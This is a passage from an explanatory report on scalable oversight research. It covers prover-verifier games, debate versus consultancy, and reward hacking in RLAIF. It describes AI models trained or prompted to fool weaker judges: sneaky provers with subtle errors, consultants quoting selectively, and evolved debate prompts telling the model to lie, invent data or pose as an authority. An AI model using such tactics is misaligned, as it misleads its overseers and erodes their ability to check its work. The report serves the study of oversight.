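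Anil, Zhang and colleagues introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) and showed that the order of play matters. If the verifier commits to a rule first, its best choice is a rule that no prover can beat. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the answer, and the verifier learns to check nothing. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for their version, but the proof assumes a prover that can compute any function, and it does not guarantee that training will find the ideal strategies.

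In one of the 2021 experiments, the verifier had to decide whether a small image contained a plus sign of a particular colour, but it could inspect only part of the image. The prover told it where to look and always argued for "yes". Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and optimized the prover's messages against it. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims, while one that had trained with a cooperative prover rejected none. (The tables call these figures precision, but the captions call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity can be zero for a verifier that also accepts every true claim.)

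### One round of the game

Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. In the main setup, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. They expanded the GSM8K problems with 100,000 synthetic ones and divided them so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same problem. Each round had two phases:

1. **Training the verifier.** The verifier saw correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learned to score the correct ones higher, using labels from the answer key. The solutions came from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
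2. **Training the prover.** The verifier stayed fixed while reinforcement learning trained the prover in two roles, which a prompt assigned at random. The *helpful* role called for correct, convincing solutions. The *sneaky* role called for incorrect, convincing ones, and its prompt asked for a subtle flaw that changed the answer.

The reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. A solution at or below the average earned −1. A solution above the average earned the difference if its correctness matched the role, and lost that amount otherwise. A wrong solution that scored above average therefore gained as much in the sneaky role as it would have lost in the helpful role.

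Both models started the next round from their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changed, so any increase in its resistance to being fooled came from the new examples.

A seemingly stricter reward worked less well. It gave the verifier's score to solutions that matched the solver's assigned role and a fixed penalty to all others. Solutions from the two roles quickly developed different styles, and a tiny classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The verifier could then identify wrong solutions by their style without learning to check the mathematics. With the main reward, the classifier did no better than chance by the last round.

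### The verifier and the helpful prover

To test the verifiers, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers that played only the sneaky role. Over five rounds, these provers needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute were still vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the fifth round.

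The method failed at both extremes of verifier size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced weak provers with garbled solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself. They could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused the failures.

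The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that its accuracy rose half as much as it did with training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give final accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training on correctness alone. Together these figures imply that accuracy started at around 40%.

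The main human test had 75 raters, who got 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, with the training rounds in random order. After excluding four raters who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 verdicts. Raters judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, they did as well as on the original model's solutions, so the game had helped the prover solve many more problems without making its solutions harder or easier to check than they had been at the start.

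### The sneaky prover's errors

The sneaky prover's early solutions often had several obvious mistakes. One solution, about the time spent on three exams, added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. Three rounds later, a solution about the cost of paint was mostly sound but divided 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it called for four gallons instead of three. Similarly, when GPT-4 rated short passages from the solutions, the average passage became more valid over the rounds, while the worst passage in each solution remained clearly flawed.

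People also found the later errors harder to catch, although they still judged a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on helpful solutions, because it comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Only ten raters took part, and they had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline in their accuracy, though practice should have had the opposite effect. The same raters' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds of a different training scheme, which is some evidence against fatigue. The paper's abstract reports the decline without mentioning these problems.

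### Why correct solutions became hard to check

Raters made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a prover trained only to get the right answer. Its reward depended on the final answer alone, so nothing discouraged it from repeating itself or writing steps nobody could follow. The solutions grew longer as the prover solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right. Legibility fell most on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful.

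Some of these errors may come from the scoring. The researchers told raters to judge the whole solution, but their automatic grader checked the final answer. If they also used that grader's results to score the raters, a rater who rejected a nonsensical solution with the right final answer would have been counted as wrong.

Still, this prover's work became harder to judge even though training did not reward it for winning anyone's approval. Experiments that test whether human raters make more mistakes after training therefore need the answer-key control too. Training on correctness does not always have this effect, however, and Wen and colleagues did not find it in their programming run with the full tests.

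Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by making solutions readable a *legibility tax*. They think their estimate of it may be too high, because the prover's explanation was also the reasoning it used to reach the answer. A prover might need messy reasoning to solve the problem, but it could write a clean version afterwards.

### Persuasion that the reward asks for

The sneaky prover is an example of what Wen and colleagues call I-Sophistry, because its developers deliberately rewarded convincing wrong answers. Its success shows how persuasive optimization can make a model when persuasion is the goal. Subject to the pilot's flaws, it also shows that errors chosen to fool a small model can fool people, which matters for RLHF, where a reward model stands in for the raters. But neither finding shows how often a model trained for approval would develop such errors as a side effect. The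 helpful prover trained against the same verifier and became more accurate, because its reward also depended on correctness.

Prompting a model to mislead a verifier may work less well than training it to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answers to difficult science questions and prompted it to defend wrong ones. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model, the rate was 9.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models and questions differ too much from those in the OpenAI study for a comparison to show how much training adds.

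Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version closer to ordinary approval training, in which the prover had no assigned role and its reward was the verifier's score. They call this *iterative Goodharting*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. When the prover trained long enough against an early verifier, its accuracy fell below 20%, the researchers' threshold for ending a round. They then added its solutions, with correct labels, to the verifier's training data. In later rounds the collapse generally took longer, and some verifiers withstood all 8,000 steps. The pilot found no significant change in human accuracy under this scheme, so the experiment shows that optimizing for a weak verifier's approval can make accuracy collapse, but not that the resulting errors mislead people.

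### Retraining compared with a frozen judge

If the verifier is never retrained, an error that gets a high score will keep getting one, and the prover can converge on it permanently. Retraining gives the verifier labelled examples of that error. OpenAI explains that the same trick then fails in the next round, so the prover needs a different one. Once the easy tricks stop working, correct work may become the easiest way to score well.

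*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compares the two conditions more directly, using a search that repeatedly altered programs and kept the version a verifier scored highest. The search ran for 250 steps on 40 tasks, and a separate *gold* reward measured the programs' true quality. Against a frozen learned verifier, the search found an exploit within about 15 steps, and the gold reward stayed at 0.178. When the researchers updated the verifier with real outcomes each round, the gold reward reached 0.297 and was still rising at the end. With a verifier that had no exploitable errors, it reached 0.869. Updating helped considerably but closed less than a fifth of the gap between the frozen and error-free verifiers, because the learned verifier was too simple to score the programs accurately. The updated verifier also came to score the search's programs below their true value.

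The updates require a way to determine which outputs are wrong without relying on the verifier. In the OpenAI experiments, the answer key was used to label the verifier's examples and to determine the prover's reward in both roles. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) applies a similar game to single steps of reasoning. Its generator receives a reward of 1 for a wrong step that the reward model accepts, 0 for a wrong step that it catches, and −1 for a correct step. This scheme also needs an independent check on whether each step is correct.

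*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reduces the need for human labels. The developers alternated between training a verifier of mathematical proofs and training a model that writes them. For proofs that were hard to check, they spent more computing power on verification and used the results as new training labels. This is promising where extra checking reliably uncovers errors, but if all the checks miss the same error, the new labels will repeat it.

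### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. They trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, then froze it. A *translator* rewrote the solver's working for a small verifier and had to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator argued for a wrong one. They also removed correctness from the definition of completeness, which now requires only that the verifier accept the translator's solution when the solver's answer is right.

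They used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters as solver and translators, and a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion as verifier. These are the accuracies on 1,024 test problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained on correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, which explains why accuracy hardly changed. That rate is less impressive given that the translator's prompt included the answer and an instruction to end with it. The prover in the ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its solution, which Kim and Lee acknowledge could be another main cause of that game's low accuracy.

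A translator could learn to argue convincingly for wrong answers, since the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems. The theoretical version of the game does reward convincing explanations of those answers. The reward used in training corrects for this, again by relying on the answer key. Its sign reverses when the solver is wrong, so a more convincing explanation gets a lower reward once its score is above average.

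Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translated solutions more easily. They report that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but one of their examples suggests that shorter is not always more legible. The problem asks how many books a library lends in total over two days if it lends 42 on the first and three times as many on the second. After eight rounds, the faithful translator worked out 42 and 126, then gave the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator wrote almost the same two steps but gave the wrong answer, 126.

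## Selecting persuasive arguments: one adviser versus two debaters

A prover-verifier game needs an answer key to label the solutions that fooled the verifier. Debate is a proposal for questions where nobody has an answer key. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI agents to argue against each other in short statements. A person then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. A person who would have missed a flaw might recognize it once an opponent points it out.

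Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in 2023. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that consultancy also has the same structure as much everyday use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

Several teams have made the arguments in these formats more persuasive without changing any model's weights, either by best-of-N selection or by improving the prompts.

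### Judges who could not see the story

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used hard questions from QuALITY, the same reading test that Wen and colleagues used. The arguing models could read the whole story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens long. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting, and the models' arguments.

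In a debate, two models defended opposite answers for three rounds. In each round, they wrote at the same time and could respond to each other's earlier arguments. In a consultancy, a single model defended an answer the researchers assigned to it. The researchers ran language-model consultancies once with the correct answer and once with the wrong one, so a judge who always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

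The models could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly and unverified if it didn't. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so both formats had the same total limit of 900 words. The language-model judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, and the word limits kept the models from easily exploiting this.

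The researchers made the arguments more persuasive in two ways. With best-of-N, they sampled up to 32 arguments and kept the one that a preference model, usually GPT-4-Turbo, rated most likely to win over the judge. With critique-and-refinement, another model wrote several critiques of a draft, the preference model picked the most helpful one, and the arguing model revised its draft. The preference model had neither the story nor the correct answer, so it could select only for persuasiveness.

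To measure persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues used the *win rate*, the share of questions on which the judge picked a debater's answer, averaged over both assignments of the answers. They also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of optimization, and fitted Elo ratings like those in chess. If two debaters have ratings *A* and *B*, the first one's predicted chance of winning is

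1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

For example, with best-of-16, GPT-4-Turbo had a rating of 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had −60, so the formula gives GPT-4-Turbo a 76% chance of winning. The researchers then fitted two ratings for each debater, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. The difference between the two ratings measures how much easier it is to argue for the truth.

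### Opposite trends

With the most persuasive models, judges did better with a debate than with a consultant.

| | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The main human test used 21 judges and 47 questions. The researchers chose these judges from 30 recruits by how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without checking the verdicts against the correct answers. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds.

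With more optimization, the judge's accuracy fell in consultancy and rose in debate. As consultants became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers gained more than those defending correct ones. In debate, the advantage of defending the correct answer grew as debaters became more persuasive. The trend in debate also held for two other language-model judges. The choice of language model affected persuasiveness more than selection did, so the trend partly reflects differences between better and worse models.

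There is less evidence that the trend holds for people. Khan and colleagues tested two less persuasive debaters on human judges, who were less accurate with them than with GPT-4-Turbo. But the debaters were different language models and debated different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of optimization.

### Why persuasive consultants lowered accuracy

Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending wrong ones. Optimization then had more room to improve the defense of wrong answers, and may have done so by finding deceptive approaches.

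The first part of this explanation follows partly from arithmetic. When a consultant defends correct and wrong answers equally often,

approval = (true positive rate + false positive rate) / 2, and

accuracy = 1/2 + (true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2.

The true positive rate cannot exceed 100%, so once approval passes 50%, accuracy can be at most 150% minus the approval rate. A judge who believes the consultant 90% of the time can be right at most 60% of the time, and a judge who always does so will be right exactly half the time. Raising approval far enough must therefore lower accuracy, whether or not the consultant has learned to deceive.

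The judge in this experiment was probably close to that limit. Julian Michael, who worked on the 2023 study that introduced consultancy, said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge was far too exploitable and believed the consultant about 90% of the time. With an accuracy of 54%, this would mean that the judge accepted about 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones, which would leave consultants arguing for correct answers almost nothing to gain.

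Debate has no such limit. The judge must choose between the two answers, so it cannot approve both. When a model debates a copy of itself, its average win rate is always 50%, so greater skill can change only which side wins. Michael added that when his group trained the debaters and used a better-calibrated judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debate was still the only format with a significant positive trend.

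Human judges' mistakes give some support to the second part of the explanation, about deception. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they failed to get key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants often quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided passages that would refute it. However, this analysis covers only heavily optimized consultants, so it does not show that optimization made them more evasive.

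In debates, the opponent could supply the missing passage. The most common problem in debates the judge got wrong, found in 67% of them, was that the debater with the correct answer chose its quotations poorly. That would explain why more skilled debaters helped the judge.

Some of the advantage of arguing for the correct answer may instead come from the models' earlier training. Models assigned to defend a wrong answer often conceded, so the researchers adjusted the prompts and chose plausible wrong answers to reduce this. The researchers acknowledge that debate might work less well with models willing to deceive.

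### The role of verified quotes

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by letting the models use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. With either one adviser or two debaters, a GPT-4-Turbo judge was most accurate when it saw only quotations and least accurate when it saw only arguments, so free-form argument helped the wrong side even in debate.

Selecting for persuasiveness also raised the number of verified quotations, and 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations. So the judges were rewarding evidence that the models could not fake, though the models could still quote selectively. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' reading task had no such check on quotations.

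Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where debaters can offer evidence that the judge can verify. Otherwise, a debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer is right, and the judge couldn't check it. They suggest that debates in other fields would need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics. Many questions, including how well a plan will work, can't be settled by quoting a text.

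### When the consultant chooses its answer

Making a consultant defend a wrong answer half the time shows how persuasive a model can be when it is wrong, but not how often it would choose a wrong answer. Suppose a judge accepts 94% of correct answers and 86% of wrong ones, as in the calculation above. With assigned answers, the judge is right 54% of the time. If the consultant chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, the same judge would be right 86% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have criticized assigned consultancy as a benchmark.

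Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both versions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the only judges were four language models of equal or lower ability. In three sets, the judge could not see an article that Gemini could, as in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as Gemini.

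When the researchers assigned the answers, judges were again more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. A judge who answers alone is a more demanding baseline. Compared with that baseline, debate clearly helped most judges when the article was hidden from them, although they did better still when they read it. When nothing was hidden, debate helped judges of intermediate ability slightly or not at all, and it made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate.

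In *open consultancy*, the consultant defends the answer it would choose. To study this, Kenton and colleagues reused the conversations in which the assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. Gemini's answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

The consultant convinced the judges about equally well whether its choice was right or wrong. The judges caught more wrong choices in *open debate*, where a second model argued for the other answer, but they also rejected more correct ones. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy than open debate on the questions with a hidden article, because deferring to a model that is right 88% of the time works well. Even if debate doesn't raise overall accuracy, it may still be preferable for training, where approving a wrong answer reinforces it.

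Wrong answers also fooled judges more often when the consultant chose them than when they were assigned to it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model mostly chooses wrong answers on harder questions, which resembles the composition effect. Experiments that assign answers may therefore underestimate the false positive rate on a model's own mistakes.

The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker than in the earlier study. Stronger debaters made the judge more accurate on questions with a hidden article but made little difference on the other text questions. Higher-rated debaters did not clearly gain a larger advantage from defending the correct answer. Selecting the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise Gemini's rating without significantly improving the judge's accuracy. The researchers call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a way to train models.

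One plausible reason for the difference is that persuasive debaters help most when they supply information the judge lacks. When the judge already has all the information, a better debater can help only by improving the judge's reasoning.

Results with newer models are also mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' answers before and after they read a debate, to separate the debate's effect from what the judges already knew. Debate helped people, while consultancy left accuracy near 50%. In one condition, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 85% to 79% with Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall could be chance.

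### A critic instead of a rival answer

Most real tasks don't come with two answers to choose between. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model write a solution and argue for it, while a *critic*, another instance of the same model, decided whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples.

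Nobody optimized the arguments, so the experiment tests only how well each format separates right answers from wrong ones. The paper gives false positives as a share of all verdicts. Dividing by the share of solutions that were wrong gives these approximate false positive rates:

| Solver and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and its defense | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 36% | 49% | 22% |
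| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 40% | 70% | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 64% | 61% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 40% | 42% | 42% |

On the puzzles, hearing the solver defend its solution made the judges much more likely to accept wrong solutions. They were still more accurate overall, because they rejected fewer correct ones. The share of wrong verdicts fell from 24% to 19% for the Gemini judge and from 37% to 30% for the Claude judge.

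Adding the critic lowered the false positive rate by 23 to 28 points for the first three pairs, compared with the defense alone. It did not help the gpt-oss pair or a fifth pair of smaller Qwen models. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge approved one wrong program even though the critic had correctly pointed out that it would fail when *n* = 0. The judge wrote that the program handled this case separately, but the program contained no code that did so.

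The researchers treat this condition as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Debate also helped less with a stronger judge. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller judge, the benefit shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. For the three pairs that benefited from debate, further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

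The critic was free to agree, so the format was closer to a second opinion than a contest. In the forum discussion *when does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers conceded that their debate format was not adversarial. It therefore provides little evidence about a critic that wins by persuading the judge to reject good work.

The team's earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, another programming benchmark, show how errors in an answer key can be mistaken for persuasion. The measured false positive rate was 90% in debates and 30% when the judge saw only the solution. The researchers traced the increase to errors in the benchmark. One task, for instance, required a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test accepted only a series one day shorter, so a judge who approved a correct program would appear to have been fooled.

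### Selecting the solution that survives criticism

A critic may improve the judge's verdicts without improving the solutions that optimization produces. Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) measured the solutions directly. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that a solution was correct, and the researchers calculated which solutions best-of-N would select.

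With an ideal critic, the method would choose the solution with the highest score after its most damaging critique. If *J*(*s*, *c*) is the judge's score for solution *s* after critique *c*, this is the solution that maximizes

min over *c* of *J*(*s*, *c*).

In practice, both sides selected from a limited sample. If the solutions are ranked from 1 (worst) to 50 (best) by score, best-of-*n* picks the solution with rank *r* with probability (*r*/50)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/50)^*n*. It picks the top solution 18% of the time with *n* = 10 and 33% with *n* = 20. The researchers could therefore vary the strength of selection without generating new solutions.

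Without a critic, selection on programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, whereas Zhou's selection of programs had left accuracy about the same. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the same kind of selection against the judge raised accuracy by about 20 points. Optimizing against a weak judge can therefore raise or lower accuracy depending on the task, even with the same solver and judge.

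Adding a critic lowered approval and raised accuracy on the programming problems and on formal proofs in Lean. A rebuttal from the solver raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. On programs and puzzles, debate also beat a solver given the same amount of extra thinking, so the extra text does not fully explain the improvement. On proofs, the extra thinking worked better than debate.

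Optimizing the critic added almost nothing on average. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but selecting the most damaging of those critiques usually did not. The benefit seems to come more from steadier scores than from competition between increasingly skilled opponents.

The post's example of a successful critic is only partly reassuring, because the critic persuaded the judge to reject a wrong program with a wrong calculation that the judge did not catch. The program used an incorrect formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a tree. One critique tested the formula on a tree with two branches of length one, miscalculated the average as 6, which matched the formula, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A stronger critique gave 4 as the correct answer, which was also wrong, and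 the judge's confidence fell to zero. The tree is a real counterexample, since the correct average is 5: one step to the first end point, one back to the center, and three more on average to reach the other end.

The study's main analysis covered only 28 problems, which the researchers chose because Sonnet solved them at most 60% of the time. Results on 30 randomly chosen problems were broadly similar. The solver and critic could not reason privately before writing, which weakened the critiques because the critic often listed several false flaws before reaching a real one. The researchers note that best-of-N is a weaker form of optimization than reinforcement learning and cannot discover a trick that works across many problems.

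### Prompts evolved to persuade

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) optimized the debaters' instructions instead of selecting individual arguments. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters using these prompts competed on QuALITY questions, and a language model wrote new versions of the more successful half of the prompts. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters played all the roles, and the judge could not see the story.

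One group of prompts evolved to win debates. In the other group, pairs of prompts evolved to help the judge choose the correct answer, which required an answer key. The researchers then compared the judge's accuracy on the training questions and on new ones. A large drop on the new questions means the prompts overfitted the training questions.

Accuracy dropped less with the prompts evolved for persuasion than with those evolved for truth in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of training questions. The largest difference was 13.9 points, for the smallest model with three training questions. Its accuracy fell by 11.7 points with the truth prompts but rose by 2.3 points with the persuasion prompts. With 100 questions, the difference favored the persuasion prompts by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, but favored the truth prompts by 1.6 for the middle one.

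A prompt that learned nothing from the training questions would show no drop, so a small drop does not by itself mean high accuracy. Reedi and colleagues report stronger evidence, which is that the persuasion prompts were often at least as accurate as the truth prompts on new questions. The two sets of prompts differed in their objective, in whether they evolved singly or in pairs, and in how the model was told to rewrite them, although the paper describes the objective as the only change. Any of these differences could have affected overfitting.

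More persuasive prompts also tended to make the judge more accurate, with a correlation of 0.89 in one run. That run included a prompt style the researchers had deliberately kept bad, which may account for some of the correlation.

In a run with the smallest model and 100 questions, logical prompts improved most at first, but deceptive prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Early deceptive prompts included "You lie" and "You invent data". Later ones told the debater to pose as a leading authority and cite an overwhelming consensus. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion should not be the only objective because it can reward deception, and they propose also rewarding correct answers.

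## Training models to win debates

Training changes a model's weights, unlike selecting arguments or rewriting prompts, so a debater can learn a tactic on one question and use it on others. That tactic might be finding better evidence or using a trick that persuades the judge regardless of the question.

Some experiments assign each debater an answer to defend, so they can measure only whether the judge becomes more accurate. In others, one model writes its own solution and a critic attacks it, so they can also measure whether the first model gets more solutions right.

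### Debaters trained on short stories

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael assigned each debater an answer to defend. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on hard questions from QuALITY, and again hid the story from the judge and marked genuine quotations. Each debater gave two speeches and could respond to its opponent only in the second.

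The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human judges' verdicts. The ordinary version agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before any consultancy training, which would have made it too easy to exploit.

The model first learned to imitate debates between people and between GPT-4 debaters, then practised against copies of itself. On each turn, the debater in training wrote two speeches, so a two-turn debate branched into four transcripts. A closing speech's score was the judge's final confidence in that debater's answer, and an opening speech's score was the average of that confidence across the two transcripts that included it. Each debate produced three pairs of alternative speeches, and two debates on each of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs. The researchers collected pairs this way twice.

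They trained on the pairs with a modified form of DPO. The usual method records only which speech is better, but this one also used the size of the difference. For speeches with scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the debater learned to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of 80%, while scores of 0.80 and 0.75 give 59%, so near-ties had little influence. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

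Training raised the debater model's estimated win rate against its other training checkpoints from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 new questions also rose by 4 percentage points, a small increase but very unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier attempt at Anthropic to train debaters had found no significant increase in judge accuracy.

Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent. They tested these consultants in three formats, and averaged the judge's accuracy over all the checkpoints:

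| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, neither written in reply to the other | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with replies | 77% |

Accuracy did not clearly change in any of the consultancy formats as the consultants became more persuasive. The judge accepted the consultant's answer only 36% of the time before training and about 50% afterwards, so the ceiling on accuracy in the experiment by Khan and colleagues does not explain this result.

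Training made the consultants more persuasive, as the judge's acceptance rates show. The consultants defended right and wrong answers equally often, so if the judge's accuracy stayed at about 68%, it must have accepted 54% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones before training, and 68% and 32% afterwards. Both rates rose by 14 percentage points, which nearly doubled the judge's false positive rate without lowering its accuracy.

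### What the debaters learned

The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the original model's. The trained consultant quoted 70% less, although this trend was barely significant. Of the quotations in its second speech, 98% repeated those in its first.

The debaters' habits also carried over better than the consultants' to a judge not used in training. Across checkpoints, debaters' win rates with the training judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge. Their weaker transfer is more reassuring about other judges than Zhou's result, in which wrong answers optimized against one judge also fooled several others.

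The debaters' refutations of each other did not seem to help the judge, although Irving and colleagues had hoped refutation would be the main benefit of debate. Double consultancy, which has no replies, came within 2 points of debate, and the judge was just as accurate after one turn of debate as after two. Most of the improvement over a single consultant came from seeing the evidence for both answers.

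Training against an opponent still had its own effect. With only one turn, debate and double consultancy look identical to the judge, so they differ only in how the models were trained. With the original models, the judge was equally accurate in both formats. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy checkpoint. A plausible reason is that an unsupported claim wins less often when the judge sees it next to a well-supported one, so training rewards it less.

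These results concern the judge. The researchers assigned the answers the models defended, so the experiment could not show whether debate training makes a model choose correct answers more often.

### A solver and a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose 2024 study compared the formats without training, tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). They trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with its weights fixed, as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, and they kept half for testing.

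The judge could solve 67% of the test problems itself. The policy initially solved slightly fewer but soon overtook the judge. This resembles a likely future arrangement in which an older model supervises the training of its successor.

The policy played two roles with different prompts. As the solver, it wrote a solution and a final answer. As the critic, it read the solution and wrote a short critique. It could reason privately in both roles, and the judge saw only the finished text.

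The judge gave eight independent verdicts on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward *r* was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was 1 − *r*, with no check against the correct answer. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Penalties also applied to badly formatted outputs and to critiques over a word limit.

The baseline was ordinary RLAIF, with the same solver and judge but no critic. In another run, the solver trained on the true answers to show roughly how much improvement was possible.

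### Measuring the judge

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the answer key. Let TP and FP be the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and correct solutions that it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the hypothetical policy in this report's first table, which gets half its answers right both before and after training, the coefficient falls from 0.41 to 0.23.

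Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in this coefficient. The measure suits debate because it falls when the judge becomes either too lenient or too harsh, and a critic has an incentive to make the judge too harsh. But the composition effect can also lower the coefficient without a model misleading the judge. That effect cannot fully explain the fall in the baseline, because the solver's accuracy eventually fell too.

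### How debate changed training

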